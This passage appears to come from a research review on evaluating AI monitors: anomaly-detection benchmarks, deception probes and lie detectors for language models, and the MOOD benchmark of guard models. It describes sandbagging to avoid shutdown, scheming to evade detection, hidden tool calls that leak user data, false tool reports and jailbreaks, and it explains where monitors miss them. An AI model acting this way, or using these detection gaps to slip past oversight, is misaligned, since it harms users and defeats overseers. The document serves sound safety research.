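The frequency row partly reflects sample size. Each benchmark had at most 6,000 points, so at an anomaly frequency of 0.1% it had no more than six anomalies, which would make it hard to show that even a good detector works well.

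To compare these properties with the choice of algorithm, Emmott and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicted each score, then removed one factor at a time. The full model explained 50% of the variation in AUROC (on a transformed scale). Removing the identity of the source dataset lowered this by 24 percentage points, removing all four properties by 18, and removing the algorithm by only 5. For average precision, which summarises precision down the ranked list and was measured relative to chance, the full model explained 64%. Removing all four properties lowered this by 40 points, removing frequency alone by 23, removing the source dataset by 12, and removing the algorithm by 4. On either measure, a vendor can change the result more by choosing the test data than by improving the detector.

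The choice of datasets can even change which algorithm does best. Isolation Forest, which gives high scores to points that a few random splits separate from the rest, did best across the whole collection. Emmott and colleagues could make a different algorithm do best on AUROC, and yet another on average precision, by keeping only four of the 19 datasets. They also tried a trivial rule that scores each point by its distance from the average of all points. Isolation Forest's AUROC was only about 11% higher than this rule's on average, and two of the eight algorithms did worse than the rule, although they suspect that they had set those two up poorly.

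### Testing by scenario

Ten years later, simple rules were still competitive. In *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025) scored each case by the share of its features that fell below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the training data. On ADBench, a large collection of datasets, this rule ranked second of five methods, ahead of two that use neural networks, though the differences were not statistically significant. But the rule fails completely on some easy problems, such as detecting an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, because each of the anomaly's features has an ordinary value.

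Averaging results over dissimilar datasets hides such failures. Röchner and colleagues therefore propose testing within scenarios, which are groups of applications with the same technical requirements. Experts identify an application's requirements. Monitoring patients in intensive care, for example, requires immediate processing and high recall. The tester then compares detectors only on datasets that share the same type of anomaly, kind of data, time limit and relative importance of missed cases and false alarms. Searching a medical database for errors would be a different scenario, because it can run overnight and should find many kinds of error rather than the same one repeatedly.

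A good result in one application then gives some reason to expect good results in others in the same scenario, though Röchner and colleagues accept that it does not guarantee them. Their list of requirements is provisional. Dividing applications too finely would leave too few datasets in each scenario to test anything, so they would keep a scenario only if it covers a minimum number of applications, and would consider merging scenarios in which the algorithms perform indistinguishably.

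### Network intrusion detection

Röchner and colleagues group network intrusion and financial fraud into one scenario because in both an adversary disguises the anomalies and investigating each flag is expensive. Detectors for this scenario therefore need high precision above all, and precision is the metric that the usual benchmarks overstate most.

According to Emmott and colleagues, anomalies make up 1% to 10% of the data in most published experiments, and sometimes as much as 30%, but estimates for many security applications are around 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. The chat monitor whose precision was 0.09% at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a precision of 91% on a benchmark where 10% of the cases are anomalous.

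Attackers also change their methods, so Emmott and colleagues do not accept studies that train detectors on the labelled attacks from the 1999 KDD Cup contest as evidence about real intrusions. Newer datasets, such as UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, come with results for each category of attack, and these can show which categories a detector misses. Röchner and colleagues still find that analysts' workload and the cost of false alarms get too little attention.

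A detector has to handle differences in normal traffic as well as new attacks. A university's network carries file transfers and experiments that would look unusual at a bank, so a detector fitted at the bank could raise many false alarms at the university even if its recall stayed the same. Axelsson's suspicion about the DARPA trial, in which the attacks changed but the background traffic did not, applies to any benchmark recorded on one network. A better test would fit the detector and its threshold on one network, then measure the rates of false alarms and missed attacks on another.

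### Detectors that claim to need no training

Some recent detectors are zero-shot, meaning that operators use them on new data without first training them on it. Most rely on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad and varied data. The model predicts or reconstructs a time series, and the detector flags the points where the model's error is large. The impossibility theorems rule out a detector that works on every unfamiliar source, but one built on a foundation model might still work on most real sources.

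*When Foundation Models are One-Liners*, a 2026 conference paper, compares five families of foundation models (MOMENT, Chronos, TimesFM, Time-MoE and TSPulse) with two one-line rules, the variance in a moving window and the squared difference between values. No family performed significantly differently from the rules, regardless of model size or input length. According to the paper, this is because anomalies are not consistently harder to predict than normal data.

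One possible reason is that a model can adapt to a lasting fault as easily as to normal operation. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), this happened on data from a water-treatment plant, so the model's error rose at the start and end of the fault and fell in between. Such a model may be useful for finding when something changes. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* lists the plant's dataset, SWaT, as flawed, but this mechanism doesn't depend on the benchmark's scores.

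Results in *RATFM* (2025) are more favourable to zero-shot foundation models, which outperformed the existing methods in the comparison. Two of these models, MOMENT and Time-MoE, are also among those that did no better than one-line rules. Both results could be right if the existing methods were no better than those rules either, and the older benchmarks give some reason to suspect this. The models in *RATFM* improved further when given a similar example series, so some information about the target data still helped.

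The strongest positive result is for TimeRCD, a zero-shot detector trained on synthetic data. *Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that it ranked first among zero-shot models in 38 of 64 comparisons, and first against methods trained on the target data in 35. The 64 comparisons use four measures on each of 16 datasets, so they are far from independent, and TimeRCD's own developers ran them. TimeRCD beat a moving-variance baseline overall, but the baseline remained competitive on several datasets. Together these studies support trying a zero-shot detector on one's own data alongside a one-line rule, but they don't justify buying one just because it is described as "universal". They all concern time series, so they are weak evidence about detectors that monitor conversations.

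### A checklist for auditing a benchmark

1. Plot a few dozen cases with their labels, and look for unlabelled events that resemble the labelled ones.
2. Find out who decided what counts as an anomaly, and on what evidence.
3. Run a one-line rule and the distance from the average on every dataset. Judge the detector by its margin over the better of the two.
4. Put random scores through the same scoring code as many times as the developer ran the detector, and keep the best result. If it comes close to the detector's score, change the measure.
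5. Check where the anomalies fall. A rule that always flags the last tenth of the data should do no better than chance.
6. Count separate anomalies, not anomalous points, when calculating a confidence interval. A stretch of 1,000 points is one case.
7. Read the code that chooses the settings. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) documents released code for detecting anomalous graphs in which test labels guide this choice, while cautioning that the published results may not have come from that code.
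8. Ask for results by type of anomaly, and recalculate precision at the base rate of the intended traffic.

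## Testing lie detectors, whose labels are uncertain

A tester who doubts a label in an anomaly benchmark can usually check it by plotting the data. Labels for lies are harder to check, because whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the model "knew", and nobody can observe that directly.

Even so, the first results were excellent. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, published *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They fitted linear probes to the activations of Llama-3.3-70B on contrasting pairs of honest and dishonest prompts, then tested them on role-play, a simulated trading bot that hides an insider tip from its boss, and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive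 replies. The researchers warned that this performance was still not good enough for a robust defence.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. Correcting it cut recall at a 1% false positive rate from at least 96% to 73.2%. AUROC doesn't use a threshold, so this mistake could not affect it. Recall also matters to developers who train a model against a lie detector. According to *Avoiding AI Deception*, from the research group FAR.AI, such training can produce either honesty or evasion, and high recall is one of the conditions for honesty.

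### When a false statement is a lie

A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia may be lying or may just be mistaken. To call the answer a lie, a tester needs evidence that the model believes Sydney is not the capital. Here, a model "believes" something to the extent that assuming so helps predict its behaviour, a definition taken from *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025).

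Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept three kinds of evidence for a belief:

- The transcript contains it. A tool reports that a test failed, and the model tells the user that it passed.
- The model gives the contrary answer, with high probability, once the tester removes the pressure to lie and changes as little else as possible.
- The model could not have done well on its training data without taking in the fact.

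When the transcript shows whether a statement is a lie, anyone can label it and reuse the label for other models. Otherwise the label usually applies to only one model, since the same sentence can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. Because lying depends on what the model believes, a lie can happen to be true if the model was wrong about the fact it meant to deny.

In everyday use, lying also means intending the listener to believe the statement. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, gives the example of a model that says Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then places the city in Luxembourg. The contest's definition would count this as a lie, although nobody would be fooled. An agent can also mislead its user without making a false claim, by leaving a failed step out of its report,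 and even a perfect detector of false statements would miss this.

### Why the labels are often doubtful

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to detect strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. They argue, for three reasons, that researchers lack examples that anyone can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest.

Some deceptive behaviour is a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without planning to, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will think. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably closer to the insect. Testers can check by changing what the audience believes and seeing whether the behaviour changes. For example, a dog that wants to play outside may whine as if it needs to go out. If it keeps whining when its owner clearly doesn't believe it, it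 has probably just learnt that whining opens doors. Few published test sets include such checks.

Role-play also makes lies hard to label, because a model that treats a scene as fiction may not be trying to deceive anyone. One prompt in MASK, a popular honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also wrote stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would probably write such a prompt, it often named AI safety researchers, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. They acknowledge that the question may itself have made the model suspicious.

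Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Testers often ask a question neutrally, ask it again under pressure and call the second answer a lie if it contradicts the first, which assumes that the belief stayed the same. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect, and after MASK prompts, a single line telling the model to stop role-playing almost always restored its usual identity. The plain "You are Qwen" prompt may therefore have produced a sincere error rather than a lie.

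Testers can look for knowing falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. Examples are then easier to produce, but the labels are still uncertain, because a falsehood can also be a reflex, a piece of fiction or the result of a changed belief. Labels can also come from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. These labels are fairly reliable when the model spells out a plan to deceive, but a test built on them contains only lies of that kind, so a detector that merely recognises talk of deception will pass.

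Researchers can also train a model organism, a model deliberately trained to misbehave so that they can study it. But teaching a model to deny something doesn't show that the model believes it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of organisms and, in most of them, found limited evidence that the models held the supposed beliefs. They also point out that proving a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build test cases only from lies that some method already detects.

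None of this shows that lie detectors fail. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple lies might work on strategic ones. Their objection is only that nobody can currently show this. How much the missing evidence matters depends on how the detector is used. Cooney and colleagues note that an auditor who uses a detector as one clue among many can benefit even if it tracks something that only correlates with lying. But a developer who wants to state with 95% confidence that a model has no hidden goal needs to know that the detector tracks the model's beliefs.

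### Transcripts that give the answer away

Correct labels are not enough if the transcript reveals them, for example through an instruction to lie that appears only in the lying conversations.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found signs of this in probes on Google's Gemma 3 models. The main dataset had 1,000 examples labelled honest and 1,000 labelled deceptive, which differed only in the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation). In 29% to 41% of the deceptive examples, the model may have ignored the instruction and answered correctly. The probe scored these as highly as confirmed lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 respectively on the 27-billion-parameter model. It had therefore detected the instruction, or perhaps an intention to follow it, and not whether the answer was false.

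Hiding the instruction from the monitor removes the most obvious clue to the label, but others remain. EleutherAI chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it had always got wrong. It paired all 120 with the same reply, in which the model apologises and says it doesn't know. The reply is false for the first 60 and true for the rest. Although the replies were identical, three other language models, acting as judges, reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether a judge model could answer the question itself predicted the label even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Models learn from much the same text, so if one can answer a question, another usually can too.

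This shortcut may work in practice, but it is fact-checking, so it will fail where the watched model has information the judge lacks. EleutherAI's main contest entry worked similarly, with a small judge that answered each question itself and then assessed the claims in the reply. It reached a mean AUROC of 0.926 on the validation data without access to the watched model's internals, and adding internal signals raised this only to 0.945.

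The cleanest remedy is to test the detector on true and false statements that use the same words. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two model organisms that both deny having a particular hidden goal, though only one has it. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, so a monitor that reads only text has no basis for telling them apart. A probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

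### The Anthropic Fellows study

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested the common explanation that lie detectors perform poorly because they learn from the wrong kind of lie. Much training data is off-policy, meaning that someone else wrote the lie or forced the model to produce it. The researchers instead collected on-policy lies, which models produced themselves under pressure.

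The researchers built 12 settings and gathered about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. Some settings pressured the model to deny a fact, flatter a user's mistaken opinion or play chess badly to avoid a shutdown. In another, examples taught the model that a star marks the right answer. The model then chose a wrong answer that was starred and explained its choice without mentioning the star.

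To label lies, the researchers asked the model each question neutrally, recorded its answer as its belief, and asked again under pressure. If the second answer contradicted the first, they treated the case as a candidate lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates using the correct answers, and about 25% of the labels changed. The worst setting was self-sycophancy, which tests whether a model judges a message differently when told that it wrote the message, with 46% of labels unstable. The original rule for sycophancy had counted any change towards the user's opinion as a lie, although a hint also makes some answers change at random.

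The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to detect whether a transcript contained a lie, using about 5,000 examples at a time. They trained on half the lie types and tested on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the held-out types, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and neither longer training nor combining datasets eliminated the difference between the trained and held-out types.

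Larger models did much better without any fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked about the lies. Models also did better when asked whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. These scores may overstate how well prompted monitors work, because the labels came from another prompted language model, which may make the same mistakes. In the debate settings, the system prompt told the model to lie, and a monitor that can read that prompt can easily spot the instruction.

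Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor transfer but did not test them directly. Other evidence bears on each.

A model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In the star example, the process that produces the explanation may carry no trace of the star's influence, in which case training cannot teach the model to report it. The advantage of third-person questions fits this idea. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a similar test with a leaked answer key and asked models whether they would have given the same answer without it. In Qwen3.5-9B and larger models, the yes/no probabilities distinguished almost perfectly between honest answers and answers the key had changed. The question mentioned the key, which may have helped, but lack of access cannot be a general barrier.

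Some responses labelled as lies may be reflexes, and the unstable labels for self-sycophancy support this. But if this were the main cause of poor transfer, sycophancy should have transferred worst. Instead, detectors trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on others. Sandbagging was the hardest type for detectors trained on other lies, even though GPT-5 and a human agreed on nine of the ten sandbagging labels they both checked.

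Role-play may have changed the models' beliefs, which would explain why detectors trained on factual lies failed on role-play. This is a weaker explanation for the failure on sandbagging. One could test directly for changed beliefs by asking the model the neutral question while it is still in character but has no reason to lie.

Surface similarity predicted transfer best. A detector trained on a model's denials that it could do an ASCII task worked well on deliberately bad chess, where the model also claims to lack ability. This is the shortcut problem again, and on-policy data did not prevent it here.

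### Transfer from one deception dataset to another

Earlier results on Liars' Bench, a 2025 test collection by Kretschmar and colleagues, were similar. The collection includes lies induced by prompts and by fine-tuning. Cooney and colleagues report that Apollo-style probes performed near chance in many of its settings, as did classifiers that read a model's answers to unrelated follow-up questions.

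Label errors may explain some of those failures. In one setting, the user says that a correct answer will help build a biological weapon, and wrong answers are labelled as lies. Smith and colleagues tried an early version on Gemma 3 27B, which often gave a wrong answer and then told the user it had done so on purpose. Kretschmar and colleagues have since revised the setting, but Cooney and colleagues still report label noise in it. Another setting, in which models misstate their own identity, inspired the experiment with Gemini and Qwen, so that experiment's labels may also be wrong.

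An independent replication of Apollo's method used Apollo's three datasets on five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Mean AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from the dataset the probes were trained on, but averaged 0.468 over 30 tests on a different dataset. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging scored between 0.157 and 0.273, so they usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than deceptive ones. The role-play data are free conversation and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers, and even the smallest model had a nearly perfect AUROC within the sandbagging set, which suggests that the probes relied on formatting. The 70B model that Apollo tested had written all the replies, so the replication shows how small models represent another model's lies rather than their own, and it doesn't refute Apollo's results on the larger model.

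Kumar found a similar pattern using text from Gemma 3 itself. The table gives AUROC for the 27B model. The first dataset uses instructions to answer falsely, the second uses deceptive characters, and the third takes cases from MASK.

| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
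| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The 0.77 shows that some transfer is possible, and on the 4B model the role-play probe reached 0.87 on instructed lies and 0.85 on MASK. Kumar also refitted the probes at the layer that worked best for the test dataset and found no improvement on average, so a poor choice of layer probably isn't what caused the loss. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because the six cross-dataset scores above average 0.42, while the follow-up analysis meant to repeat them gives 0.60.

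EleutherAI tested five linear probes on a broader collection of deception datasets. Each probe did significantly worse than chance on at least one dataset, where it tended to score honest cases as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

### Training choices that helped

Varied style helped, though less than the headline figures suggest. Kumar asked the Gemma models to answer like a pirate, a poet, a robot and so on. A probe trained only on neutral prose fell from near-perfect scores to chance on the 27B model. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested on four others, which raised mean AUROC from 0.485 to 0.983. But the new probe also read a different layer, and the comparison changes when the layer is held fixed:

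| Training data | Layer | Mean AUROC on the four unseen styles |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral only | 27 | 0.485 |
| Neutral only | 34 | 0.921 |
| Neutral plus four other styles | 34 | 0.983 |

Most of the recovery came with the change of layer, so Kumar's conclusion that narrow training data entirely caused the collapse is too strong. The gain from 0.921 to 0.983 is still useful, and the 4B model showed a similar one (0.916 to 0.979). All these probes may still be detecting the instruction to lie, which stays in the prompt whatever the style.

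Training a probe on text from the right domain seems to matter more than training it on text the monitored model wrote. In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025), Kirch and colleagues tested probes for eight behaviours. A change of domain reduced the probes' performance more than training on off-policy text, which the monitored model did not write, and it affected deception probes the most. A developer who cannot get on-policy lies from the intended setting may therefore do better with off-policy lies from that setting than with on-policy lies from another.

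The best evidence for large and varied training data comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, almost all of them off-policy for the models they probed. They made most of the transcripts by taking an existing dataset and adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by a true or false reply. The context determines each label, which avoids much of the doubt about what the model believes. Half of the transcripts contain a falsehood, and the researchers controlled for length. Where they used replies that a model had generated itself, they added off-policy ones too, so that a probe could not use the text's origin as a clue.

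Probes trained on FIBS transferred to quite different tests. On politically sensitive questions that Chinese models tend to answer falsely, AUROC was at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. That test excluded answers that the judge did not rate as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which makes it easier than live traffic. Performance at detecting agents secretly pursuing a second task was still improving at about 153,000 training examples.

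They also tested eight model organisms that deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five, 0.81 and 0.83 on two more, and 0.63 on the last. Cooney and colleagues had reported much worse results on their organisms, with a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of honest cases correctly passed) of 0.52 for an Apollo-style probe and 0.65 for a probe trained on the follow-up question "did you lie?".

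The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, and because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged and honest denials that it had not flagged. Their result is also weaker evidence for probes than it seems, because comparing the model's own probabilities of admitting and denying the lie gave a median AUROC of 0.913 on the eight organisms, against 0.908 for the probe.

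Adding a well-chosen follow-up question takes little compute and often helps a lie detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", score the transcript once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and use the difference between the two scores. Anything that raises both scores equally, such as an odd topic, cancels out. In the agent tests, the wording of the question changed AUROC by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen model, but by no more than 0.06 on models with at least 9 billion parameters.

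It is unclear why varied data helped here and not in the Fellows study, because the studies differ in several ways and neither tested which difference explains the result. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on about 153,000 examples, against about 5,000 at a time in the Fellows study. They also had cleaner labels, used detectors that read activations instead of answering a question, and monitored mostly newer models.

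### How wrong labels change a score

Random labelling errors make a good detector look worse. If a share e of the labels in each class is wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, then

measured AUROC = e + (1 − 2e) · true AUROC

If 20% of labels are wrong at random, a detector whose true AUROC is 0.90 scores 0.74, about what Hopkins and colleagues measured on unfamiliar lies. A perfect detector would score only 0.80. But the detectors in that study reached 0.95 on familiar lies, which would be impossible if more than 5% of those labels were wrong at random. Random label errors can therefore explain the gap between familiar and unfamiliar lies only if the labels for unfamiliar lies were wrong much more often.

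Systematic errors have the opposite effect. If GPT-5 consistently mislabels a certain kind of role-play as lying, a detector can learn to do the same and score well by repeating the mistake. Its score then drops on other lie types, where the mistake doesn't recur. The 0.95 therefore overstates how well the detector identifies lies, and the drop is little evidence of whether it could detect real ones.

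Researchers can also use doubt about labels to explain away failures. When their probe scored only 0.63 on an organism trained to underperform at maths, Hollinsworth and colleagues argued that the model might not believe it had the hidden goal in that context. The score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour, which gives their argument some support. But a tester who re-examines labels only after bad results will raise the average even if the new labels are no better. The labels behind good results need the same review, and the reviewer should not be able to see the detector's scores.

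That review has to cover more cases than usual. In the Fellows study, one person checked GPT-5's labels on 65 examples across seven categories and agreed with 53 of them. Agreement on nine out of ten sandbagging cases is compatible with a true agreement rate from 56% to almost 100%. With agreement on 90 out of 100 cases, the range would narrow to between 82% and 95%. Testers should report the agreement rate for each type of lie. They should also report detection separately for cases where the transcript proves the model's belief, where a neutral question revealed it, and where only a judge's opinion supports it.

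## Adding an anomaly detector to catch unforeseen failures

Guards, probes and lie detectors tend to lose recall on kinds of failure missing from their training data. An anomaly detector needs no examples of harm, so a developer might run one alongside a guard model, hoping it flags what the guard misses. Feng and colleagues tested this idea in May 2026 with their benchmark MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) and concluded that anomaly detection should be a standard part of monitoring.

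### Making sure that a failure is unfamiliar

Outsiders don't know what data a commercial guard model was trained on, so testers can't show that a kind of failure they collect is new to it. Even a new kind would soon lose its value as a test, because developers would add it to their next training set. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guards on data that excluded seven kinds of failure, then tested the guards on those seven.

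The training set has 85,164 conversations, each labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of chats with an AI assistant. One language model wrote replies with a requested degree of harmful intent, and another judged how harmful each reply was.

In four of the seven test sets, the prompts differ from anything in training:

- Jailbreaks hide a harmful request in encoded text, an invented setting or irrelevant material.
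- In false tool reports, the assistant claims that a failed call worked or that a non-existent tool exists.
- In hidden tool calls, the assistant secretly does something extra. In one example it checks whether 17 is a prime number, and also emails the user's chat log and profile to someone else.
- Insecure code contains security holes that the assistant doesn't mention.

In the other three, the prompts are of the familiar kind and only the replies are new:

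- In scheming, the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful goal and a plan to avoid detection.
- In extreme sycophancy, it flatters the user whatever the user says.
- In controlling, it subtly steers users towards acts that will harm them.

The researchers had a language model check samples of the data for each defining property. It found the property in at least 92.8% of test conversations and at most 7.8% of training conversations, and they attribute most of the training matches to the model's mistakes. The 7.8% figure is for controlling, the kind that the guard detects best, so controlling may be less unfamiliar to the guard than intended.

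All seven kinds probably appeared in the underlying language models' pretraining data, the huge body of text used for their initial training. Feng and colleagues argue that guards learn what counts as harmful mainly from later training, and the low recall on several kinds supports this claim.

### How each detector works

The guard ensemble consists of five guards trained separately on the same data. Each scores the conversation, and the ensemble takes the highest score. If the guards' scores differ on an unfamiliar conversation, one high score may be enough to flag it.

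For the perplexity detector, the researchers fine-tuned a language model to predict the safe training conversations. The detector reads a new conversation and records the probability p that the model gave each token before seeing it. The usual formula is

perplexity = 2ˢ, where s is the average of −log₂ p over all tokens

If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4.

The Mahalanobis detector uses the guard's own activations in its last hidden layer, at the last token of the conversation. The researchers calculated the mean μ of these activations over the safe training conversations and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely they spread in each direction and how they vary together. A new conversation with activations x has the score

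d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Suppose there are only two activations, which vary independently with means of zero and standard deviations of 3 and 1. The formula becomes √(x₁²/9 + x₂²). A conversation at (6, 0) scores 2, while one at (0, 4) scores 4. The point (6, 0) is further from the mean in a straight line, but it scores lower because safe conversations reach 6 on the first activation more often than they reach 4 on the second. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) used the same distance but measured it from the nearest of several classes, whereas Feng and colleagues treat all safe conversations as one group.

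To combine a detector with the guard, they add the scores:

combined score = guard score + λ · anomaly score

The weight λ is needed because Mahalanobis distances typically range from 50 to 100, while guard scores are much smaller. The researchers chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations at a 1% false positive rate, so they needed no examples of unfamiliar failures to set it. They also reset the threshold for the combined score. For example, if λ is 0.05 and the new threshold is 5, two conversations with the same guard score of 0.5 and distances of 60 and 95 have combined scores of 3.5 and 5.25, so the monitor flags only the more unusual one. When using both anomaly detectors, the researchers first put the two scores on a common scale and averaged them.

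### What the detectors added

The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B. Each threshold flags 1% of the familiar safe conversations, or about 22 of 2,160.

| Kind of failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False tool reports | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
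| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average, all eight rows | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published average catch rates, 38.8% for the guard alone and 45.7% with both detectors, include familiar failures. On unfamiliar failures only, the guard catches 31.3% on average, and adding the detectors raises this by about 8 points. Both rates are lower than the published averages, though the improvement from the detectors is slightly larger.

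Nearly all the improvement came on kinds of failure that the guard already caught at least a third of the time, and jailbreaks alone accounted for over 40% of it. Adding both detectors changed recall by less than one percentage point on false tool reports, hidden tool calls and insecure code, where the guard was weakest.

Results on other models were mostly similar. The figures below are averages over the seven unfamiliar kinds.

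| Base model | Guard alone | With both detectors | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% | 6.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% | 7.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 33.3% | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 8.5 |

Feng and colleagues suspect that the largest Gemma model did poorly because they used the same training settings for every size. They also emphasise that a small guard with detectors can match or beat a guard 20 times larger. With both detectors, the 1.5B Qwen model does slightly outperform the 32B Qwen guard, but the 2B Gemma model falls short of even the 9B Gemma guard.

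The gain another developer can expect depends partly on which activations the detector uses. The researchers tried the Mahalanobis detector on the pretrained model and on the guard, and combined the tokens in three ways. Five of the six versions raised the published average by only 0.5 to 1.8 points, while the version they adopted raised it by 6.0. There is good reason to prefer that version, because it uses the guard's last token, where the guard learns to make its decision. But the researchers compared all six on the same test sets they used for the main results, which gives the best version a slight advantage.

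The gain also depends on the chosen false positive rate. At 0.5%, the guard's published average is 33.7%, and both detectors together raise it only to 35.5%. An operator with millions of conversations a day needs a much lower false positive rate, and the study doesn't show whether any gain would remain there. These figures come from an appendix whose results at 1% differ slightly from those in the main table, so small differences within the appendix are unreliable.

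The researchers also prompted instruction-tuned models to rate how well each conversation followed a set of written rules. This method did worse than the guard, with a published average of 18.2% on Gemma 2 9B and zero on the other five base models. The models occasionally gave safe conversations very bad ratings, so keeping false alarms to 1% required an extremely strict threshold. Asking the same models about their certainty worked better as an addition to the guard, raising its average on Gemma 2 9B from 38.8% to 41.2%.

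### Why perplexity and the ensemble missed so much

Perplexity averages over the whole conversation, so a few very surprising tokens have little effect. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 1/4, perplexity is 4. Lowering ten of those probabilities to 1/1,024 raises perplexity only to about 5.3. Lowering half of them to 1/16 raises it to 8, even though no single token is very surprising. Extreme sycophancy resembles the second case because the flattery runs through the entire reply. Tool deception resembles the first case. In one MOOD example, the assistant calls a mortgage calculator when the user asks for a pizza, but very few of the tokens have high perplexity.

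Dilution explains why adding perplexity didn't improve recall on tool deception, but not why recall fell. It may have fallen because tool calls are very regular text, which a language model may predict more easily than ordinary chat. The weighted sum would then score them as especially normal.

Research on images found a similar problem years earlier. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a generative model, which estimates how probable an image is, on photographs of animals and vehicles. The model then rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than new photographs of animals and vehicles. The house numbers took an average of 2.39 bits per dimension to encode, compared with 3.46 for the photographs, and fewer bits mean a higher probability. Two other types of generative model gave the same result. The effect did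 not occur when the model was trained on house numbers and then scored photographs. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), the effect is strongest when the new data are simpler than the training data.

The most probable outcome can also be very unusual. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the single most probable series of 100 tosses is all heads. But this happens only about once in 38,000 series, and a typical series has around ten tails. A detector that flags only improbable series would never flag the all-heads series. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed flagging data whose probability is much higher or much lower than that of normal data. This detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the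 high probabilities of unfamiliar images to errors in the model's estimates. Under either explanation, a detector that flags only high perplexity can miss unfamiliar text that is easy to predict.

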